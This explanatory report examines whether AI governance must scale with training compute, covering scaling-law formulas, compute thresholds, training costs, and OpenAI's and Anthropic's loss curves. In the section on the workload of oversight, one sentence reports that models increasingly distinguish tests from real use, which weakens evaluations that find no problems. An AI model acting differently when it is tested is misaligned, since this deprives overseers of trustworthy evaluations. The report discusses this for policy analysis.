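# Scaling laws and global AI governance: whether rules must grow with compute and capability

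## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude have improved fairly regularly as their developers spent more computation on training them. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to this pattern. Some people conclude that if models' abilities grow steeply and predictably, the system of rules, tests and inspectors that keeps models safe must grow with them and extend across borders. Others disagree. They may doubt that danger increases with computation at all, or accept that it does but doubt that any institution could keep up.

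Much of this turns on how developers build a model, and on what they have to buy in order to do it.

### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. They first gather and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts pieces of the data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers track progress using the loss (or log-perplexity), the quantity that appears in the scaling laws. It measures how badly the model predicts unseen text on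 average, so lower is better.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks and reward it for completing them well. Sometimes people judge the outputs, though a program can judge mathematics and code. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites an estimate that refining a finished model used to cost, typically, less than 1% as much as the original training. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

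Inference is the running of a trained model. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Pistillo and colleagues estimate about 3×10^23 operations for training and 3×10^11 for a single inference, so the model would have to run a trillion times before inference used as much compute as training. With hundreds of millions of users this can happen, and total inference compute can then exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Reasoning models use even more because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. A regulator who monitors only pre-training therefore misses a growing source of capability.

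### What a power of ten means in chips, time and money

"Compute" is the field's word for all this calculation. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts the total number of operations, while chip makers advertise a speed, FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rating to the car's top speed. Because the totals are enormous, people write them as powers of ten, and it is easy to misread 10^24 and 10^26 as close when the second is a hundred times the first.

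To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. Chips don't always run at peak speed because they have to wait for data and for other chips, and Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the transaction price for renting an H100 in mid-October. The calculations below use that price and 30% utilisation.

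| Training compute | H100-hours | Time on 100,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.94 million | 9 hours | $2.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 million | 4 days | $26 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 94 million | 39 days | $260 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 940 million | 13 months | $2.6 billion |

These figures are rough. Across the full range of utilisation and prices that Denain and Wu allow, with an hour costing $1.50 to $3.00, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $120 million to $560 million. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated $104 million for a run of that size and about $10 million for one of 10^25 FLOP.

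Actual training runs fit this account only loosely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI puts the same run at about 5×10^26 FLOP and lists it as the largest known, though later models may well have passed it. Together, the chip-hour and FLOP estimates imply that the chips ran at about 57% of their rated speed, far above what Denain and Wu assume. The Grok 4 estimates rely on vague company statements and could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

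Hardware capacity is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

"Training compute" here means the total number of operations used to train a model, but Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which is the smaller part of the effort. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth of it going to the final runs of the models it released. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, generating data and unreleased models.

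### What governance covers, and three ways it could scale

Governance, in this debate, covers every arrangement by which people outside a development team can constrain it. Laws bind developers in one jurisdiction. Standards describe careful practice, and many are voluntary. For example, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. Testing includes red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do harm before criminals do. Under a licensing system, companies need official permission to train a model or export a chip. Treaties are binding agreements between states. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds incident reporting and the training of officials to the list. It examines 24 countries and finds that most have a fairly full set of institutions but are weaker at technical evaluation,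 checking compliance and holding anyone to account.

Most proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. People who say that governance of these models "must scale" may mean any of three things.

People who say that rules must grow with compute and capability may mean that stronger models should face stricter duties. A law can do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties or prohibitions apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A law can also use a capability threshold, which applies the duties once tests show that a model has a specified ability.

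They may mean more staff and money for the people who do the checking. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The companies under inspection are rich. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Caputo (2025) was already asking in January 2025, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, how the EU's AI Office would spread its scarce resources over the models it might have to cover.

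This second meaning is implausible if taken literally. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, and an agency of 100 people that grew at that rate would employ 312,500 after five years. The number of large models is a better guide to the workload, and Epoch AI projects that it will less than double each year. But the work per model is growing too, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to trust a test that finds no problems.

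They may instead mean wider geographic reach. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a global body at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

A government can have any one of these without the others. It can write strict duties for strong models and pay nobody to enforce them. A treaty can cover the whole world and require its members only to file an annual report.

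### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for scaling governance along with AI runs like this.

1. Capability rises predictably with compute. As developers add data and computation, loss falls so reliably that companies, and regulators too, can roughly forecast a model from its inputs, as Caputo explains. The trouble is that a forecast of loss is not a forecast of skills, and models sometimes turn out to have abilities that nobody predicted.

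2. Compute and efficiency will keep rising fast. Epoch AI measures the growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance requires, improves as well. Analysts multiply the two to get effective compute: a run of 10^26 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of a chosen base year counts as 10^27. Against this, Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical duration, about nine months, around 2027, which could slow the growth.

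3. Danger rises with capability. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Critics answer that harm also depends on who can use a model, with what tools and under what safeguards, so that neither compute nor general ability measures it well.

4. No state can contain the danger alone. One country's law does not bind a developer in another, and controls on hardware leak: Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Yet a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, on machines that only one Dutch firm builds, so a handful of governments might control most of the supply without a global treaty.

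5. Compute is measurable and controllable enough to tie rules to. Developers can estimate it before training, officials can verify it afterwards, and, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Chips are also physical objects that an official can inspect and license, which *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives as one reason why compute became the accepted shorthand for the frontier. But an ability does not stay expensive for long, and Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

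One premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose the first fails because developers find ways to improve models with little extra pre-training. If the third premise holds, models would still become more dangerous and the case for governing them would be as strong as before, but rules tied to pre-training would no longer work. In early 2025, Caputo feared that this would happen just as new methods raised the risk.

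### Necessary is one claim, feasible another

The first four premises bear on whether matching governance is necessary, meaning that serious harm is likely without it. The fifth bears on whether anyone can achieve it, which is a separate question because governance could be necessary even if no one can achieve it. The fifth premise answers only part of that question, since a workable international rule also needs governments willing to sign it and verification, a way for the parties to check that the others obey.

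Many people in the industry accept the first claim but concede that the second is not yet true. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could push capability beyond human understanding or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They wanted the option of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances, but wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that by September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that development needs to slow, but stressed that acting on the agreement would be much harder.

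*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several international schemes, among them Belfield's plan for an AI agency and a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear treaties, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" from Ramiah and colleagues that would combine FLOP caps with chip registries. All of them depend on technology that is not yet good enough for regulators to use, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. There are also political obstacles, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists weak consensus, divergent positions and high coordination costs.

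The reverse combination, in which global rules are feasible but of little use, gets less attention but is coherent. If most of the danger came from small specialised models, or from careless use of ordinary ones, governments could still count chips, register large training runs and inspect data centres. That system might run well for years and do little about the main threat. If the few states along the chip supply chain could contain the danger between them, a worldwide treaty might be achievable but unnecessary.

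A tamper-proof meter for AI chips would make a treaty easier, but it wouldn't show that the world needs one. Rapid growth in AI capability, in turn, isn't evidence that governments can keep up with it. Feasibility can also change quickly once someone pays for the engineering, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for. One signatory warned that the effort has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

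## What scaling laws predict

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes, recording the loss of each, and fitting a formula to the results. They can then use the formula to estimate the loss of a model nobody has trained yet.

Engineers calculate loss one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 25%, the loss is 1.39. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%.

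### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models at OpenAI with anything from under a thousand weights to 1.5 billion. They found three formulas:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text and C the training compute. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants chosen to fit the curves (about 8.8×10^13 weights, 5.4×10^13 tokens and 2.7×10^28 FLOP) and have no deeper meaning. Each formula applies when nothing else limits the model's performance, so the one for weights, for example, assumes plenty of training text.

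All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by 11% whether the run grows from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^22 to 10^23. Some of the trends held across more than seven powers of ten. But at a large enough scale the formulas predict a loss near zero, which is impossible because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. Kaplan and his co-authors expected the curves to level off at some point.

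Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. Working at DeepMind, they trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, which reflects the unpredictability of language itself. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite number of weights, N, and B/D^b is the added loss from having a finite amount of text, D. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives the training compute, C. For every token, each weight takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

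The two studies differ on how a developer with a fixed compute budget should balance more weights against more text. According to the 2020 formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and did better on nearly every task. Developers had therefore had poor guidance for two years, even though the 2020 curves fitted very well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) later traced the disagreement to technical details, such as how the 2020 study counted the computation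 in a network's last layer and how it tuned its smallest models.

### What ten times the compute buys

The 2022 constants also needed correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data points read off one of the original charts and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They found that the published constants fitted the data badly and disagreed with two other methods in Hoffmann's paper. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

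For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the refitted formula gives the lowest loss with about 96 billion weights and 1.74 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then 1.8172 + 0.0731 + 0.0695, or 1.960. The same calculation for larger runs gives:

| Training compute | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite text | Predicted loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 | |
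| 10^25 FLOP | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each reduces loss by less than the one before. Each also costs ten times as much as the one before. At October's rental price for H100s, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP adds about $23 million, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 adds about $234 million. Over that hundredfold increase, the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.1% to 15.3%.

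With the original constants, the predicted losses are 1.911, 1.845 and 1.799. The curve has the same shape, but its last value is below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could reach under the refit. A loss of 1.80 is therefore possible under one fit but not the other, although both are based on the same experiments. This conflict arises because the curves are extended far past their data. Training Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model on their largest amount of text would have used only about 5×10^22 FLOP, and 10^26 is 2,000 times that.

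The table also assumes that developers want the lowest loss for their compute, which often isn't true. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens because a small model is cheap to run. The training took about 7×10^23 FLOP. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for such a model. A developer who chose the best balance of model size and training data could reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute. So a regulator who knows only the FLOP total can't calculate the loss, even with the right formula.

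### What the curves hold fixed

Researchers found these formulas by observation, and nobody has derived them from an accepted theory of how neural networks learn. They hold as long as the developer keeps the same kind of network, quality of text, way of splitting text into tokens and training procedure. Some changes matter little. Kaplan and colleagues found that, within a wide range, it made almost no difference whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. But a developer who finds a better method or cleaner text gets a lower loss from the same compute, and then has to fit the constants again.

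The formulas also assume that models train only on new text, but good text is limited. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times gives almost the same loss as training on new text, but that further repetition soon stops helping.

Scaling laws can forecast loss very accurately when the training recipe stays the same. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data.

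### From loss to abilities

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the loss deserves this attention. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of data. Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same problem. But regulators worry about what a model can do, and they cannot tell from a loss of 1.88 whether it can find a flaw in a bank's software.

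Researchers have disputed for years how a model's loss relates to its abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models stayed near zero across several powers of ten in compute and then jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP, even though their loss had been falling smoothly. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on current models give little warning of what later models will be able to do.

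*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produces the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets the full answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic problems, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

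This explains many of the charts, but gradual improvement in a skill can still produce sudden results when a task is all or nothing. A program meant to break into a computer fails if even one of its ten steps is wrong. OpenAI saw a similar effect in 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese business press account of Pachocki's essay, the company had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions started to arrive one after another when the loss reached about 0.76. Because a proof is such a strict test, the models' skill may well have been improving gradually for months, even though mathematicians saw the results arrive suddenly.

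The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every sudden gain in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes did about equally well on a task if they had the same loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested how sudden gains could fit with a smooth loss curve. In their account, a model learns many separate skills, each rather abruptly, starting with those that help most often. If the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth fall in average loss.

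Attempts to predict task scores in advance have had mixed results. OpenAI was able to forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. In the same report, OpenAI said that other abilities were hard to predict, such as a reasoning task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Multiple-choice tests cause a particular problem because a forecaster has to know how the model will spread its probability over the wrong answers as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

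### The break in OpenAI's curve

Until late 2026 outsiders had to apply all this to frontier models without knowing their losses, because companies kept the figures secret. On November 22 OpenAI published them for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It measured all of them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. 虎嗅网's article gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with recent models below 0.8. (The text and possibly the units differ from those of the 2022 study, so these numbers can't be set beside the 1.9 in the worked example.)

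The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the loss data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because each line is fitted to a handful of models. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

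Scaling laws alone imply the opposite. If compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's drop in loss should be a little smaller than the last. Either something changed in 2026 or something was wrong before.

The figures for individual models suggest that something was wrong before GPT-5.3. Most of the early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the figures then changed very little. 机器之心 puts GPT-4o at 0.904 and o3, a 2025 reasoning model, at 0.902. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 after almost three years. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. The fall resumed with GPT-5.3 and reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An internal model that METR left out of its fit is already at 0.732.

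### Why the curve bent

Pachocki's essay links the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research. If better models help find better training methods, and those methods produce better models, progress no longer depends only on how fast people can work. Some evidence supports this. 虎嗅网 cites an OpenAI report in which AI agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. One researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra said a key insight came out of discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested changes.

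The timing doesn't fit AI assistance well, though. The curve bends in February 2026, and a model that appeared then came out of research done mostly in 2025, when the agents were even weaker. AI assistance better explains why the loss kept falling in the autumn than why it started to fall in the spring. The researchers' stories also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI assistance.

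gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training during those two years. On this account, the company had unused ideas and more computing power than its earlier runs had needed, and it could use both once it solved its technical problems. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a flagship run takes three or four, so there was time to scale up further. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

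A rough calculation supports the idea of a catch-up. If the 2020 exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, and the company's training compute had grown fivefold a year, as frontier compute in general has, the loss would have fallen from 0.99 in late 2022 to about 0.72 four years later. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.76. OpenAI's progress over the whole period was therefore slightly slower than the old formula would suggest, and it looks explosive only because so much of it came in the last year. The calculation shows that the data can be explained without a large contribution from AI, but it can't rule one out, because it borrows an exponent from web text and ignores both the floor and any improvement in methods.

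Part of the bend could also be a measurement artefact. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter. The token change can't have caused the fall in 2026, two years later.

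Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all too recent for the models to have seen. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed with the choice of text. They may not hold for OpenAI's models, but they make it less likely that the fall is due only to code.

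On this evidence, the backlog best explains the bend itself, and AI assistance has added an unknown amount since. The next year should help to separate the two causes. If the backlog was the main one, the fall should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as that year.

### Anthropic's curve

Losses from Anthropic's models can show whether the acceleration was peculiar to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 机器之心 lists the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had 0.279. Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026. Fable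 5.2, the strongest released model, has 0.237, and an internal model from November has 0.225.

Anthropic's 0.225 cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.732. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures the loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and a loss per character is several times smaller than a loss per token for the same predictions. Ivanov avoided both problems for open models by running them all on the same texts and adjusting for their different tokens. Frontier companies could do the same if they agreed on a text that none of them had trained on.

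The decline in Anthropic's loss also sped up, but by a factor of two or three, compared with seven for OpenAI. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets, by 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. The last figure is somewhat too high because it compares the release date of one model with the internal date of another.

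In percentage terms, the two companies' losses have lately been falling at a similar rate, a little under 20% a year. The sevenfold figure is therefore so high largely because OpenAI was improving slowly before. But neither a backlog at OpenAI nor a flaw in its test can explain an acceleration at Anthropic. Larger training runs are not an obvious cause at Anthropic either, since one of its founders says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Better methods, whether found by people or AI, are the most likely common factor.

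### What a regulator can forecast

Both companies' losses are for base models, before reinforcement learning, which limits what anyone can predict from them. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
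| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. It rose by another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.141. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3 despite its clearly lower loss, so an official who ranked these models by loss would have worried more about GPT-4.5 than about o3.

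Improvements in loss and ability have even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pre-training loss was flat then. When the loss began to drop steeply in 2026, the scores did not speed up as much, according to METR's analysis.

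Ivanov studied 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. Someone who tracked only loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress (his range is 35% to 75%), and a cap on loss, as some have proposed, would leave that half untouched. He isn't sure that the same share holds for closed frontier models.

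Regulators could still find loss useful. Kaplan has reservations about using it as a limit, but he calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. An agency with access to a developer's small runs could estimate the loss of the next large one and notice if the actual loss was much lower. Before reinforcement learning began, the agency would know that an unusually strong base model was coming and could have its testers ready.

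Dates are much harder to predict. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, the loss of released models would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to that window in five or six months, in the spring of 2027. At the rate that held until early 2026, it would take until 2029 or 2030. A regulator in January 2026 would have had good reason to plan on the slower rate.

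Even a correct forecast of when new abilities will appear would not reveal what they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. 虎嗅网's article makes the same point about the next window and adds that today's tests may not cover the abilities that appear in it.

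## How much of the growth comes from compute

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, yet o3 was far more capable. Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute, using that compute more efficiently, adding reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model work longer before it answers. A limit on pre-training compute directly restricts only the first of these methods, so how much it could slow progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute.

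### Growth rates

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, splits the growth into three factors. Chips improve, so a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together these roughly account for the fourfold yearly growth that the study reports for the largest training runs over the same decade. (Epoch AI's fivefold figure covers only the years since 2020.) The third factor is algorithmic efficiency. Older studies found that it triples each year, while a 2025 study that combined many benchmarks found a sixfold gain. The higher figure probably includes gains from what developers do after pre-training, because benchmark scores reflect that work too.

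Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25. Genewein and colleagues round this down and estimate, conservatively, that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply, so compute's share is easiest to calculate by converting both to doublings, which can be added. Fourfold annual growth in compute is two doublings and threefold growth in efficiency is about 1.6, so compute accounts for 2 of the 3.6 doublings, or 56%. Its share would be 44% if efficiency grew sixfold instead, and 59% if compute grew fivefold and efficiency threefold. On the long-run trend, roughly half of the growth in effective compute has come from compute itself.

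| What grows | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4× to 5× | Genewein and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3× to 6× | Genewein and colleagues |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6× | Epoch AI |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | Epoch AI |

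The last two rows differ because an agent working through a long task needs fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer hardware has improved more in those areas. The table has no row for reinforcement learning because developers do not publish comparable figures for it.

The first row may fit the years up to 2025 better than 2026. No known training run in 2026 has used more compute than Grok 4's, and most of that year's Claude models were smaller. Companies are buying far more compute than before, but they use much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

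### What efficiency does for followers and leaders

Suppose that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and that efficiency triples every year. After three years, it takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7×10^24 FLOP. At October's rental price for H100s, the cost drops from $260 million to under $10 million. If chips also provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost drops to about $3 million.

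Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences of rising compute efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more organisations can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every organisation, including the richest, gets more out of the compute it already has. For example, if efficiency rises 27-fold in three years, a company that still uses 10^26 FLOP gets what would once have taken 2.7×10^27. If its training runs have also grown fourfold a year, its effective compute is 1.7×10^29 FLOP, far above that of newcomers who have just reached its old level.

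Pilz and his co-authors concluded that large developers will usually find new capabilities first and that everyone else will follow. That delay gives governments a period in which only a few companies have a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's finding about consumer graphics cards suggests that the period lasts a year or less for the capabilities that common benchmarks measure.

### Fifty times less compute

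Magic, a small American company, achieved a much larger jump in efficiency in September. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its models with the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models from China. DeepSeek used 9.67×10^24 FLOP for pre-training. A Magic model trained with 1.58×10^23 FLOP, at a cost of about half a million dollars, predicted private computer code equally well. The raw compute ratio is 61, or 48 using Magic's fitted curve.

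The size of the gain depends on the test and the comparison model. Magic's advantage was only 12-fold on mathematics papers against a smaller DeepSeek model. On worked solutions to mathematical problems, it was 127-fold against V4 Pro but 15-fold against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

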